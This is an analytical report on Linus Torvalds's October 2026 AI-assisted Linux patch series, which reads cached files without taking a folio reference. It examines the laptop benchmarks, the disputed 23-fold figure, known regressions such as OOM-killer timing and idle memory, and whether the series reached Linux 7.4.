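The simplest case is when the kernel removes a folio during a read. The kernel can also move the folio's contents, split it, or hand it to another user without freeing it. The published accounts do not cover moving or splitting, but the design suggests where the difficulties are.

The October reads ignore the frozen count during a move, the same fault that Dickins found in Shutsemau's patch. Delayed reuse should make the move safe here, but only if the old location also goes through the grace period. The reader keeps copying from the old location, which still contains the file's data, and the kernel can't reuse that memory until the reader has finished.

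Splitting a folio is harder to handle. Suppose a 64 KB folio consists of sixteen 4 KB pages and a program reads the bytes that start 40,000 bytes into it, in the tenth page. If the kernel splits the folio into sixteen single-page folios during the copy, the bytes do not move, so a reader that has already computed their address will still get the right data. But if the reader looks up the folio's size after the split, it gets 4 KB and may treat byte 40,000 as past the end. The kernel must therefore avoid combining information from before and after the split, or detect the change and fall back. The kernel often splits a folio because someone has shortened the file, and in that case it also frees some of the new, smaller folios, which would need a grace period of their own.

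Linux can sometimes avoid copying data by moving a page out of one file's cache and passing it directly to a new user. It checks the page's reference count to make sure nobody else holds the page, but readers under the October patches are not included in that count. The grace period before freeing does not protect them, because the kernel reuses the page without freeing it. This may be why Antipov lists changed behaviour in some data-transfer mechanisms among the open problems of the series, although Antipov does not name the mechanisms.

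### What the eight patches contain

Rudra, Antipov, Linuxiac and OpenNET describe the series as a whole, so it is unclear how Torvalds divided the work among the eight patches. Their descriptions suggest three parts: reading without taking a reference, delayed freeing that makes this safe, and changes that keep the delay from using up the machine's memory.

The changes for memory use came after an earlier version failed a test. Antipov reports that the kernel's OOM killer, which ends programs when the kernel cannot find enough free memory, started too soon on a system with 2 GB of memory. Some of that memory was presumably still in its grace period. Further changes let the series pass the test but did not fully solve the problem of accounting for memory in this state. The series Torvalds published was therefore a revision, though he may never have made the earlier version public.

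No later version is known. On 16 October, *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* (Tom's Hardware) still described the work as a development branch.

### What Torvalds did and what Claude Code did

Torvalds says in the covering commit, as quoted by Linuxiac, that Claude Code produced the code, the test programs, the review behind the list of known problems and the first draft of the message, all "under my direction".

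The central ideas were older and came from Torvalds, so he probably gave Claude Code a fairly specific design to implement, in a part of the kernel he knew well. That still left a lot to work out, because RCU freeing affects so much other code. The reports do not describe his instructions, how many attempts it took or how much of the code he rewrote, so it is hard to tell how closely he directed the details.

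Torvalds is less clear about who ran the measurements: "The measurements were run on my machine." Rudra and Linuxiac both take this to mean that he ran them himself, which is the natural reading, but Claude Code can also run programs on its user's computer. Claude Code wrote the test programs, so a mistake in them could affect the results whoever ran them.

The review has a similar weakness, because the same tool wrote the code and looked for its faults. It still found problems. Those that Antipov lists as open include trouble with allocating large contiguous blocks of memory, a question about IBM's s390 architecture and the unknown processor time needed to free many pages at once. Torvalds published these problems and invited other developers to look at the disputed choices. But the review may have missed other mistakes, and Torvalds had not yet run some of the tests most likely to reveal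 them. These included xfstests, the standard collection of file system tests, and KASAN, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses in the kernel. KASAN would be especially useful because it can catch code reading memory that the kernel has already freed, which would happen if a folio were freed without waiting for the grace period. He had also not tested 32-bit builds or any other computer.

Tom's Hardware calls the series Torvalds's first patch made with the help of a language model, but Rudra notes that Torvalds had used AI in August to help fix a bug in Intel's Xe graphics driver. Both can be true if the AI only helped to find the August bug and Torvalds wrote the fix, though "AI-assisted" would then cover very different amounts of help. On 9 October, the day before the commit date, Torvalds told an audience in Prague that he used AI for "the things that I'm bad at", and gave the interface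 of a guitar pedal project as his example. The page cache hardly fits that description, because he had been writing experimental patches for this same slowdown since 2024.

### The reported bugs from 2013

There is also an unconfirmed claim that the work turned up four kernel bugs dating from 2013. Rudra, Linuxiac and OpenNET do not mention them in their accounts of the commit, and Antipov does not list them among the open problems.

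One possible explanation is a mix-up with work on the kernel's associative array, a data structure from 2013. The kernel uses it for keyrings, which store passwords and cryptographic keys. The code could plausibly contain old bugs. While discussing one in June 2022, Brennan (2022) noted that the code had no tests, even though it is easy to run outside the kernel. But reading a cached file does not involve keyrings, so bugs found there would probably have come from a separate project and be of little use for understanding the October series.

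## The speedups: who measured them and how

Torvalds measured the October series on one laptop, and his results are the only published ones whose origin is clear. The laptop's Intel Core i7-8565U is a low-power processor with four cores. Each core can run two threads at a time, which share its circuits, so the chip can run eight threads. In the main test, eight threads read the same cached file 16 bytes at a time. Torvalds also measured a single thread, and four threads on separate cores. According to Antipov, the file was on ext4 and Torvalds had switched off some of the mitigations.

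| Threads | Million reads per second, before | After | Gain | Time per read in each thread, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9–8.1 | 8.8–8.9 | 9–13% | 123–127 ns | 112–114 ns |
| 4, on separate cores | 8.9–11.6 | 25–26 | 2.2–2.9 times | 345–449 ns | 154–160 ns |
| 8 | 9.9–10.4 | 30–33 | 2.9–3.3 times | 769–808 ns | 242–267 ns |

The rates are from Antipov, and the last three columns are calculated from them. The lower end of each gain compares the slowest result after the change with the fastest one before it, and the upper end compares the fastest result after the change with the slowest one before it.

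Without the patch series, extra threads added little to the laptop's total read rate. One thread did about 8 million reads per second, and eight together did about 10 million, or one every 100 nanoseconds. Four threads did roughly as well as eight, as one would expect if the reference count limited the total.

With the patch series applied, four threads did nearly three times as many reads as one. Adding four more threads raised the total by only 15 to 32 percent, but they had to share cores with the first four.

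The single thread gained much less because no other core was using the count. Each read took 10 to 14 nanoseconds less, roughly the time two uncontended atomic operations and the check between them might take. In Falcato's small program, run on a different laptop, each such operation took about 3 nanoseconds.

The results for four threads also vary much more before the change than after it. This is normal, because contended reads depend on which core gets the cache line next. In the 2025 test by Shutsemau, the standard deviation for one-byte reads of a shared file was 4.5 percent of the average with the count and 0.4 percent without it. This variation is far too small to explain the gain in the October test.

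### Fewer cycles, at a lower clock speed

Torvalds also counted processor cycles, the ticks of the processor's clock. With eight threads, each read took about 2,950 cycles before the change and 725 after it, a fourfold improvement, although the number of reads per second only tripled.

The two results are consistent if the processor's clock ran more slowly in the second test. Before the change, 2,950 cycles took about 790 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 3.7 GHz. Afterwards, 725 cycles took about 255 nanoseconds, or 2.8 GHz. This processor varies its clock between 1.8 and 4.6 GHz, partly to limit power use, and a core waiting for a cache line probably uses less power than a busy one. The patched kernel may therefore have kept the cores busy enough to slow their clock. If so, a machine with better cooling and a larger power supply might show a gain closer to fourfold. But the cycle counts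 may also come from separate runs, which would make the comparison less exact.

### What the 99.92 percent means

Torvalds also measured where the threads were losing time. Processors can record an event called Load HITM, short for "hit modified", when a core loads data from a cache line that another core has changed. These loads are slow because the other core has to supply the new contents. Antipov reports that contention for the reference count caused 99.92 percent of these events in the eight-thread test.

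Antipov points out that this is a share of the events, not of the running time. With eight threads, the series cut the time per read by about two thirds and the number of cycles by three quarters, so contention probably took up between two thirds and three quarters of the time for each read.

The number of recorded events fell from 30,538 to 101 with the series. The profiler must have recorded only a sample, because at 10 million reads per second, each changing the count twice, the threads would have made 30,538 changes in about 1.5 milliseconds. The totals are therefore useful only for comparing the two kernels.

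If the 99.92 percent refers to the same 30,538 events, only about 24 of them had another cause. With the series applied, 101 events remained, but the patched kernel also did about three times as many reads per second, so about 75 such events would be expected if the two runs were equally long. These counts show no sign that the new method replaced the old contention with contention over something else.

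A profile like this normally identifies the cache line that holds the count and is being passed between cores. On 64-bit machines, the kernel's record for one page usually fills exactly one 64-byte line, so the same line also holds the page's status flags and a pointer to its file. An ordinary read has to check both. While other threads keep changing the count, a core may have to fetch the line again just to check a flag. Once the readers stop changing the count, every core can keep its own copy of the line, so these checks become faster too.

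Each thread in the test probably opened the file for itself, as in the benchmark that Gladyshev used for the rival series. Linux keeps a separate reference count for each open file, and when the threads of one program share an open file, every read normally changes that count as well. Sharing should therefore have produced a second busy cache line in the profile, but none appeared. Many real programs open a file once and let all their threads use it. They could gain less than the laptop test suggests, because they could still lose time to the open file's count, which is not part of the page cache.

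### The effect of switching mitigations off

Mitigations add about the same time to a read with or without the October series, so switching them off makes the percentage gain larger than it would be on a machine with the usual protections.

With rounded figures of 800 nanoseconds per read before the change and 250 after it, the gain is 3.2 times. If mitigations added 250 nanoseconds to both, the reads would take 1,050 and 500 nanoseconds, and the gain would fall to 2.1 times.

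It would probably fall further than that, because a thread that spends longer entering the kernel arrives later in the queue for the count and waits less when it gets there. If the count still allowed one read every 100 nanoseconds, eight threads would still take 800 nanoseconds per read without the series. With it, they would take 500, a gain of only 1.6 times. The real result should lie between these two cases:

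| Time that mitigations add to each read | Gain if the wait for the count stays the same | Gain if the wait shrinks by the added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 ns | 2.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 250 ns | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 500 ns | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |

The added times are only examples because it is unclear which mitigations Torvalds had switched off. A single thread took about 700 nanoseconds per read on Gladyshev's Intel server and about 125 on the laptop. Mitigations may explain part of that gap, but the processors, kernels and file systems also differed.

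On a small machine with all its mitigations on, Torvalds may have been largely right in 2024 to expect the count to matter little.

### The 23-fold figure

On 16 October, a Tom's Hardware headline reported a much larger gain, a "23x performance leap" in a synthetic test, which is one written only to measure speed. The French site Developpez repeats the figure in *Malgré les réticences, Linus Torvalds publie son premier correctif pour le noyau*, but expects the real gain to be much smaller and mainly on servers. It is not clear who ran the test, on what machine, or with which version of the code.

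The 23-fold gain must come from a larger machine or a different kind of test, because it doesn't fit the laptop's results. The laptop started at 10 million reads per second, so a 23-fold gain would mean 230 million, or about 29 million for each of the eight threads. A single thread running alone on the laptop reached only 8.9 million. The laptop's other measurements don't match either, since the cycle count fell fourfold and HITM events fell about 300-fold.

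According to Antipov, Torvalds suspected that servers with several processors would gain more than his laptop, but had not tested this. The 32-core machine on which he tried his 2024 patch would have been good for testing the October series, but no results from it are known. He had just been speaking in Prague, so he may have had only the laptop with him.

Intel's kernel test robot could also have produced such a number, but no report from it about Torvalds's branch is known. The robot automatically builds and tests kernel developers' published branches, often on large servers, and emails the developers when a benchmark becomes much faster or slower. One of its benchmarks is will-it-scale, a set of small programs that run in many copies at once. Gladyshev based the test for the rival series on will-it-scale.

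The same is true of Phoronix, a news site that regularly benchmarks new kernels. Rudra credits Phoronix as the source of the story, but no Phoronix benchmark of the series has turned up. On 13 October, *Le créateur de Linux a utilisé Claude Code* (Golberg, 2026) still described the gains as limited to one test.

The best outside support for Torvalds's result is Shutsemau's 2025 test of the older patch, which found a nearly as large gain with 16 threads on another machine. This suggests that a threefold gain is not specific to the laptop. The test didn't include the October code, which also delays freeing memory.

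### An illustration: how many threads would a 23-fold gain need?

The gain could grow on a larger machine. If the unpatched kernel stays at 10 million reads per second regardless of thread count, a 23-fold gain requires 230 million reads per second. That would take about 57 threads if each manages 4 million with the series, which is about the rate of each of the laptop's eight threads.

| Threads | Without the series, million reads per second | With the series | Gain |
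|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 times |
| 16 | 10 | 64 | 6.4 times |
| 32 | 10 | 128 | 13 times |
| 57 | 10 | 228 | 23 times |
| 128 | 10 | 512 | 51 times |

Only the first row resembles anything Torvalds measured. The rest depends on how fast each thread runs. On the laptop, each thread with its own core did more than 6 million reads per second, and at that rate about 36 threads would be enough. If mitigations added 250 nanoseconds to each read, the rate would drop to 2 million and the same gain would take 115 threads.

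The other assumption probably overstates the unpatched kernel's performance. On Gladyshev's servers, its total fell as threads were added. Falcato's benchmark of a single shared number showed a smaller drop with one of the methods it compared. The machine completed a change every 31 nanoseconds with 64 threads and every 39 nanoseconds with 128.

Gladyshev's measurements of the unpatched kernel allow a second estimate, based on real servers. If the count caused no delay at all, each thread could at best keep up the speed it had when it ran alone. Dividing that ideal total by the measured one gives a rough upper limit for any patch that removes the contention:

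| Machine | Threads | Measured total, million reads per second | Ideal total | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 12-core Intel processors | 12 | 6.48 | 16 | 2.5 times |
| | 24 | 2.33 | 32 | 14 times |
| Two 96-core AMD processors | 10 | 1.70 | 11 | 6 times |
| | 97 | 1.62 | 105 | 65 times |

The limit would pass 23 at around 35 threads on the AMD server, but on the Intel server it would stay below 23 even with a thread on every core. A 23-fold gain is therefore believable for a large server, though much of it would come from how badly the unpatched kernel performs there.

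### Programs and file systems that nobody has tested

None of the known tests of the October series used a database, a web server or any other real program. Linuxiac cautions that the threefold gain applies to a specific workload, not to Linux as a whole.

Real programs do more work between reads, so they need many more threads to reach the same limit. For example, a web server might spend 50 microseconds on each request and read the same folio once per request. If the count allows one read every 100 nanoseconds, as on the laptop, 500 threads would have to be busy at once to reach the limit. On Gladyshev's AMD server, where the unpatched kernel managed about one read every 600 nanoseconds, about 80 threads would be enough. With fewer threads, the series would save each request roughly the time needed to fetch the cache line, at most about 1 percent of the request time.

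A program that makes many tiny reads for each request would reach the limit much sooner. The customer's transaction-processing appliance that Wilcox described in 2024 may be such a case, but there is no known test of the October series on it.

The published results are for 16-byte reads, so they also leave out large reads. Shutsemau's 2025 test included 32 KB reads from 1 MB files, which took about 1.3 microseconds each. On the unpatched kernel, threads that shared a file were 4 percent slower than threads with separate files, less than the normal variation of about 9 percent between runs. There seems to be little room for the October series to speed up reads of this size, although 1 MB files would have kept contention low anyway.

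The choice of file system may matter more. XFS takes a lock around each read, and every reader of a file has to change the same number, stored with the file, to take it. Even if reads skipped the folio's count, the cores would still pass that number's cache line between them, so XFS would probably gain much less than ext4.

Gladyshev's benchmark used another file system, tmpfs, which keeps its files only in memory. Linux has long had a separate read function for tmpfs. If the October series changes only the general read function in filemap.c, the benchmark might show no gain unless its test file is on a file system such as ext4.

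## The regressions and what was done about them

Torvalds published the October series with a list of its known problems. Antipov, who describes the list most fully, reports one slowdown that Torvalds measured and one test that an early version failed. Torvalds listed the other problems without figures. No regression report from anyone else is known.

| Problem | How it is known | Size of the loss | Fix |
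|---|---|---|---|
| Reads into a buffer page that is not in memory take longer | Torvalds measured it | About 6,500 cycles instead of 4,100 | None known |
| The OOM killer starts too soon when memory is short | An early version failed a test with 2 GB of memory | Not reported | Later changes passed the test, but the accounting problem remains |
| Freed memory sits idle for a while | Follows from the design | Not measured | None; it is the price of the method |
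| Freeing many pages at once takes processor time | On Torvalds's list | Unknown | None known |
| The kernel has trouble allocating large contiguous blocks | On Torvalds's list | Not reported | None known |
| Some data-transfer mechanisms behave differently | On Torvalds's list | Not reported | None known |
| IBM's s390 architecture needs further analysis | On Torvalds's list | Not reported | None known |

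### Reads into a buffer with missing pages

When a page of the program's buffer is missing, the kernel's first attempt at the copy fails and the kernel falls back to the ordinary read. In Torvalds's test, such a read took nearly 60 percent more cycles with the patch series than without it.

Given how Linux normally copies data when a thread may not sleep, the whole read probably goes like this:

1. The kernel enters an RCU read section, finds the folio and starts to copy.
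2. The processor finds no memory behind the buffer's address. It stops the copy and raises a page fault, which starts the kernel's fault handler.
3. The handler may not sleep here, so it supplies no memory, and the copy fails.
4. The kernel leaves the read section and starts an ordinary read. It finds the folio again, raises the count and checks that the folio still belongs to the file.
5. The copy reaches the same missing page and raises a second page fault. This time the handler supplies the memory, and the copy finishes.
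6. The kernel lowers the count.

Without the series, the kernel runs only steps 4 to 6, so the first three steps account for the extra 2,400 cycles. When one thread runs alone on the laptop, a whole read with no missing page takes about 500 cycles. Most of the extra time is therefore probably spent on the additional page fault, not on looking up the folio twice.

Whether a program loses time overall depends on how often it reads into the same memory. Suppose it fills a new 4 KB page of its buffer with consecutive small reads. Only the first read finds the page missing, and the later ones can use the new method. For a thread running alone, each of those saves about 12 nanoseconds, or roughly 50 cycles. When eight threads contend for the same folio, each saves about 2,200 cycles. The table below is an illustration based on these figures:

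| Size of each read | Reads per buffer page | One thread, cycles per page | Eight threads, cycles per page and thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes | 256 | Saves about 10,000 | Saves about 560,000 |
| 64 bytes | 64 | Saves about 750 | Saves about 140,000 |
| 256 bytes | 16 | Loses about 1,650 | Saves about 31,000 |
| 1,024 bytes | 4 | Loses about 2,250 | Saves about 4,000 |
| 4,096 bytes | 1 | Loses 2,400 | Loses 2,400 |

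The table assumes that every successful read saves the same amount, whatever its size, and that the new method applies to all these sizes. With contention, two further reads make up for one failure, while a thread running alone needs about 50.

The programs most likely to slow down are therefore ordinary ones that open a small file, allocate new memory for it and read it once. Each read takes only about 0.6 microseconds longer at 4 GHz. A program that read a million small files this way would take about 0.6 seconds longer, and it would probably spend much more time than that opening and closing them.

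For large reads, the slowdown depends on how often the kernel tries the new method. A 1 MB read into new memory encounters 256 missing pages. If the kernel stops using the new method after the first failure, the read takes only about 0.2 percent longer. If it tries again for every page, the increase could approach the 60 percent that Torvalds measured. It is not clear which the series does, or whether it applies to reads of this size.

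Programs can avoid the problem by reusing their buffers. They can also write a byte to each new page before calling read(), which brings the page into memory with a single fault. But either approach would mean changing existing programs to keep them as fast as before.

The kernel could do the same thing itself by touching the buffer before it enters the read section. This would remove the second fault but add a little work to every read, including the great majority whose buffers are already in memory. A single thread gains only about 12 nanoseconds per read from the series, so even a small extra step would use up a noticeable part of that. There is no record of Torvalds trying it.

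### Memory that sits idle

Rudra describes the main cost of the series as more memory sitting idle for a moment. The amount depends on how fast the kernel frees page cache memory and how long each grace period lasts. For example, if a machine drops 2 GB of cached data a second and waits 20 milliseconds before reusing it, about 40 MB is idle at any time. The same calculation for other cases looks like this:

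| Cached data dropped per second | Idle memory with a 20 ms wait | With a 200 ms wait | With a 1 s wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GB | 10 MB | 100 MB | 500 MB |
| 2 GB | 40 MB | 400 MB | 2 GB |
| 10 GB | 200 MB | 2 GB | 10 GB |

These numbers are illustrative and were not measured. A rate of 2 GB a second is not unusual. A backup program reading files from a fast disk can reach it, because once memory is full, the kernel has to drop an old page for every new one. Antipov expects the greatest extra memory use from programs that create and delete a lot of data. Compiling software and sorting data in temporary files both do this.

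On a server with 64 GB of memory, 40 MB is less than a thousandth of the total, too little for anyone to notice. On a machine with 2 GB, it is 2 percent, which could matter if programs already need nearly all the memory.

Long waits are less common, but a single slow reader can hold up the grace period for the whole machine. By default, the kernel reports a grace period as stuck only after 21 seconds. Some kernel configurations let the scheduler interrupt a thread inside a read section. If a low-priority thread were interrupted halfway through a copy, memory freed in the meantime might not be reusable until that thread ran again. Antipov reports that Torvalds had not tested some kernel configurations, but does not say whether these were among them.

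The benchmark behind the threefold speedup could not have shown any of this. Its threads read the same few bytes over and over, so the kernel had almost no page cache memory to free. Testing the effect on memory would require reading files larger than memory, or creating and deleting many files, and comparing the speed and free memory with and without the series, but no such comparison is known.

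### Why the OOM killer started too soon

The failed test shows what can happen when idle memory is a large share of the total. Torvalds had tested the series only on the laptop, so the 2 GB system was probably a virtual machine on it, or the laptop itself with most of its memory switched off.

Before starting the OOM killer, the kernel checks whether its free memory, plus the memory it could still reclaim, for example from the page cache, would be enough. Memory in a grace period may count as neither, because it has left the page cache but is not yet free.

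Suppose a machine has 20 MB of free memory and 200 MB of cached files, and a program asks for another 100 MB. Here is what would happen if the kernel ignored the waiting memory:

| | Free | Could be taken back | Waiting | Total that the kernel counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 20 MB | 200 MB | 0 | 220 MB |
| After dropping the cached files, without the series | 220 MB | 0 | 0 | 220 MB |
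| After dropping the cached files, with the series | 20 MB | 0 | 200 MB | 20 MB |

In the last row, the kernel would treat memory as exhausted and end a program, although 200 MB was about to become free. This is a likely explanation for the failed test, since Antipov describes the remaining problem as one of accounting for pages waiting to be freed.

Counting the waiting memory as free would not fully solve the problem, because some parts of the kernel need memory at once and can't sleep until a grace period ends, for example when a network card delivers data. Their requests could fail even though the total looked large enough. The kernel could instead count the waiting memory only for requests that can sleep, and wait for the grace period to end before it kills any program. It could also shorten the grace period by interrupting the other cores, which would slow them down.

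Antipov does not say which changes Torvalds made. They were enough for the series to pass the test, so this is the only problem on the list whose fix has a recorded result. But a system that passes one test with 2 GB can still fail with less memory, a longer grace period or programs that free memory faster.

Containers, groups of programs that share one kernel, raise a similar question when each has its own memory limit. If the kernel charges a container for memory it used that is still waiting to be freed, the container may reach its limit too early. Otherwise, the container can use its full allowance again while its old memory is still unavailable to others. The published accounts don't discuss this case.

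### The work of freeing pages in batches

According to Antipov, it is unknown how much processor time the kernel would need to free large numbers of pages during long periods of heavy use. Dropping 2 GB a second means freeing about 490,000 pages of 4 KB each. With a grace period of 20 milliseconds, nearly 10,000 of them would become ready to free at once. Assuming each page takes 100 nanoseconds to free, one core would spend about a millisecond on each batch, or about 5 percent of its time.

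The kernel already does most of this work without the series, because it has to free the same pages. With the series, it must also put them in a queue, and more of the work may come in bursts, which can hold up other programs on the same core. The kernel can shorten the bursts by freeing only some of the pages at a time, but the rest then wait even longer.

A program that constantly frees and allocates memory might also run a little slower, even on a machine with plenty of it. Linux tries to reuse pages that a core has just freed, because their contents are often still in that core's cache and the next user can write to them quickly. After 20 milliseconds, other data has probably replaced them in the cache. This could affect programs that never make a small read, and only a test of such programs would show whether the slowdown matters.

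### Allocating large contiguous blocks

Delayed freeing also interferes with some operations that need a large block of physically adjacent memory. For example, Linux can back part of a program's memory with a single 2 MB huge page instead of 512 ordinary pages, which makes address lookups faster, but it needs 512 adjacent free pages to do so.

Suppose 500 of the pages in such a block are free and the other 12 contain cached file data. The kernel can copy those 12 elsewhere and take over the whole block. Without the October series, the old pages are free as soon as the move is complete, but with it they have to go through a grace period first, because a reader may still be copying from them. If the kernel checks the block immediately, it finds 12 pages it can't use, and even one would make the attempt fail.

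How serious this is depends on what needs the block. If the kernel can't find a huge page for a program, it can usually provide ordinary pages, and the program runs slightly slower. But some cameras and video decoders in phones can't work with scattered memory, so they may not start if the allocation fails.

Waiting for a grace period and then retrying should solve many of these cases. A 20-millisecond delay would hardly matter when a camera starts, but it could matter to a program that requests thousands of huge pages one after another. Antipov gives no failure rate and mentions no fix.

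The delay could also leave the kernel with fewer large blocks. While freed pages wait, the kernel has to meet new requests from other free memory, and it may split a large block to do so. When the waiting pages become available, they can merge with free neighbours, but not with pages that have since been allocated.

### Compatibility

Linuxiac lists "compatibility concerns" among the unresolved issues. Antipov's account suggests at least two, one of which is that some data-transfer mechanisms behave differently, probably those that hand over a cached page instead of copying it.

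The kernel could protect readers that are still using the page by waiting for a grace period before each transfer, but a grace period may last 20,000 microseconds, while copying a 4 KB page takes well under one. It would be much faster to copy the data instead of transferring the page. Programs would still get correct results, and the regression would be the time and memory needed for the extra copy. It is unclear whether the series already copies the data in this case.

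The other concern is s390, the architecture of IBM's mainframes. Antipov does not give the reason, but it may be that Linux on s390 often runs in a virtual machine and can mark a freed page as unused, which lets the host discard its contents. If the kernel marked the page before the grace period ended, the host might discard data that a reader was still copying. Torvalds's laptop has an Intel processor, so it could not have shown this kind of problem.

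### Responses from other developers

It is unclear whether Wilcox, Hildenbrand, Shutsemau, Gladyshev or Morton have commented on the October series. Linuxiac, Rudra and OpenNET mention no replies or outside tests, but all three published on 12 October, two days after the commit. They also mention no mailing list posting.

Someone else may have run the code by 16 October, when Tom's Hardware reported the 23-fold gain, but no regression is known from any such test. On 21 October, the Russian publisher Open Systems (2026), in *Линус Торвальдс начал писать код ядра Linux с помощью ИИ*, wrote that the patches were not in mainline because of likely regressions and would go through more review and rework. The article names no workload or tester and may be referring to Torvalds's own list, so it is weak evidence that anyone had found a new problem.

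The 2025 discussion of Shutsemau's patch suggests how these developers might respond. Hildenbrand asked then for folios to be freed under RCU, so he would probably support the general approach, but Chinner's complaint about holes in files still applies.

Chinner's other objection, that the patch served a niche workload, may now be stronger. Shutsemau's patch mostly affected programs that made short reads. But apart from the failed copies, the drawbacks of the October series affect any machine that frees page cache memory, including those that gain nothing from the series. A developer who cares about phones with little memory, or about huge pages on servers, would have good reason to ask for measurements first.

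Torvalds has a counterargument, which is that the delay should also make other kernel code safer if that code takes a reference to a folio before confirming that it is the right one. He looked for such code in October 2025 and found much more than he had expected. Reviewers who worry about that code might accept some idle memory in return, but they would probably still want to know how much.

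## Whether the patches were merged after Linux 7.3

The October series was not part of Linux 7.3, and there is no known report that it has entered mainline since. The last article to address this directly appeared on 21 October, a few days into the merge window for Linux 7.4. If Torvalds merged the code for that release, he almost certainly did so between then and 1 November, when the window closed. Such a merge seems unlikely, but most of the evidence against it is indirect.

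| Date in 2026 | Event | Status of the October series |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October | Torvalds commits the series to a separate branch, on top of 7.3-rc6 and later fixes | Public, with no target release and no known mailing-list posting |
| 12–13 October | First press reports | Unmerged |
| 16 October | Tom's Hardware reports the 23-fold figure | Still a development branch |
| 18 October (probable date) | Linux 7.3 comes out and the 7.4 merge window opens | Not in 7.3 |
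| 21 October | Open Systems reports on the patches | Not in mainline |
| 1 November | The merge window closes with 7.4-rc1 | No known merge |
| 8 November | 7.4-rc2 | Torvalds's announcement does not mention it |
| 22 November (probable date) | 7.4-rc4 | No known change |
| 29 November (probable date) | 7.4-rc5 | No known change |

At no point in this period is there a known report of the series being in Morton's memory-management tree or in linux-next.

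### From the branch to the release of 7.3

The branch appeared when Linux 7.3 was at its sixth release candidate, a stage when only fixes should be merged. An eight-patch change to how the kernel frees memory would have been far too late for that release.

The first reports treated the series as an experiment. *Линус Торвальдс тестирует использование искусственного интеллекта для создания изменений в ядре* (2026), a news item on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, says it was unclear whether the code would reach mainline or remain an internal experiment. It credits OpenNET as its source, so it isn't independent confirmation. Linuxiac also called the future of the patches uncertain and warned readers not to mistake them for a finished optimisation.

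Some headlines gave a different impression. In a headline on 16 October, Tom's Hardware said Torvalds had posted a patch "to the Linux kernel", although the article itself described a development branch. The next day, PCWPlus described him as solving one of the kernel's oldest problems.

Linux 7.3 was probably released on 18 October, judging by the changes going into mainline. Kernel Dispatch's weekly summary, *Linux mainline* (2026), counts 232 meaningful commits for 12 to 19 October and describes mostly bug fixes. The site's next daily summary, *Richer coredumps, faster opens, and io_uring hardening land in mainline* (2026), counts 286 for 19 and 20 October alone, including new features, so the merge window must have just opened. Torvalds normally makes releases on Sundays, and 18 October was the Sunday before those changes.

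### The merge window for 7.4

Maldonado's *Linux 7.4 abre su merge window con 6.753 cambios integrados* (2026) reports that by 24 October Torvalds had merged 6,753 changes, not counting merge commits, and was considering an extra week because of a family holiday. The first release candidate was still pending when Slashdot posted *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) on Sunday 1 November. It was out by the following afternoon, when WinFuture's *Linux 7.4-rc1 ist da* (2026) reported on it. If 7.3 came out on 18 October, the window lasted the usual two weeks, so Torvalds seems not to have taken the extra week.

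Slashdot, quoting Phoronix, gives 19,671 commits since 7.3, the most ever for a merge window. Torvalds's eight patches would be about one in 2,500 of those commits, so a general summary could easily omit them. The overviews at the top of Kernel Dispatch's summaries for 19–20 October and 25–26 October don't mention the series. But together the two summaries count only 904 meaningful commits, less than 5 percent of the total, and they don't cover most days of the merge window. The second, Kernel Dispatch's *Linux kernel daily* (2026), is mainly about network file systems.

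The code's history would be much better evidence. The Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/mm/filemap.c, branch v7.3-rc1* (2026) shows how memory-management changes normally reach the kernel. Morton tagged 501 commits for Linux 7.3 on 18 August, and Torvalds merged them on 21 August. The merge message lists more than sixty patch series by title and developer. Gladyshev's series for speeding up the reference count is not listed, so it was not in that batch either.

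If the October series went into 7.4 by the same route, Morton's pull request for that release should list it, probably under Torvalds's name. The 7.3-rc1 history ends seven weeks before the branch appeared, so it cannot show whether the series was merged. The pull request and the later history of filemap.c would answer most of the question, but this assessment uses neither.

The later history of filemap.c should show whether the kernel now reads cached data without taking a reference, because the general read function is in that file. It might not show a partial merge, because developers could have merged the delayed freeing of folios first, as a separate change, and the code that frees folios is mostly in other files. Finding that change would also mean checking the page allocator and mm/folio.c, which was called mm/swap.c until the 7.3 cycle.

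### Why a merge in 7.4 is unlikely

The series became public about eight days before the merge window opened, which left little time for testing in linux-next. Torvalds had tried it on one laptop, and he still had important tests to run and known problems to fix.

Torvalds was also travelling during the merge window. In *Linux 7.4-rc2*, his announcement of 8 November, Torvalds (2026) explained that he had therefore put off a set of automated edits, most of them one or two lines long, and afterwards had trouble finding the motivation to deal with them. It would be odd to delay such simple edits and still merge a large change to memory management in the same two weeks.

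Linux 7.4 may also be a bad release for an experiment. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, reports that people expect it to become the next long-term support release, which developers would keep fixing for years after newer versions appear. Many companies build their products on these releases. That expectation encourages developers to get finished work merged before the window closes, which may partly explain the record number of commits. A mistake in memory management would also do more harm in a long-term release, because the affected kernels stay in use for so long.

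A merge would probably have made the news as well, since several outlets covered the branch within a week and the role of AI in the large merge window made headlines. Still, reporters could have missed it among nearly 20,000 commits, particularly if only part of the series was merged.

None of this rules out a merge, since Torvalds controls mainline and can add his own code without anyone's permission. But he posted his 2024 patch to the mailing list, and the 2025 patch he developed with Shutsemau was posted there too. Merging a much larger change without any public review would depart from how both were handled.

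The merge window closed on 1 November, so the series should not have entered mainline later in the cycle. A third of rc2 was mostly changes to file systems, memory management and processor support, but Torvalds called the release fairly benign and did not mention delayed freeing or faster reads. Later candidates arrived on the usual weekly schedule. *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4* (González, 2026) reported the fourth on Monday 23 November. A week later, *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones* (González, 2026) reported the fifth and described the release as entering its final stretch.

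If the series is not in Linux 7.4, it could next be merged in the window for the following release. Linux 7.4 should come out between 13 December and 3 January, assuming the final candidate is between rc6 and rc9, and the next merge window would open the same day. After another nine-week cycle, the following release would come out between mid-February and early March 2027.

### Two other speedups that did go in

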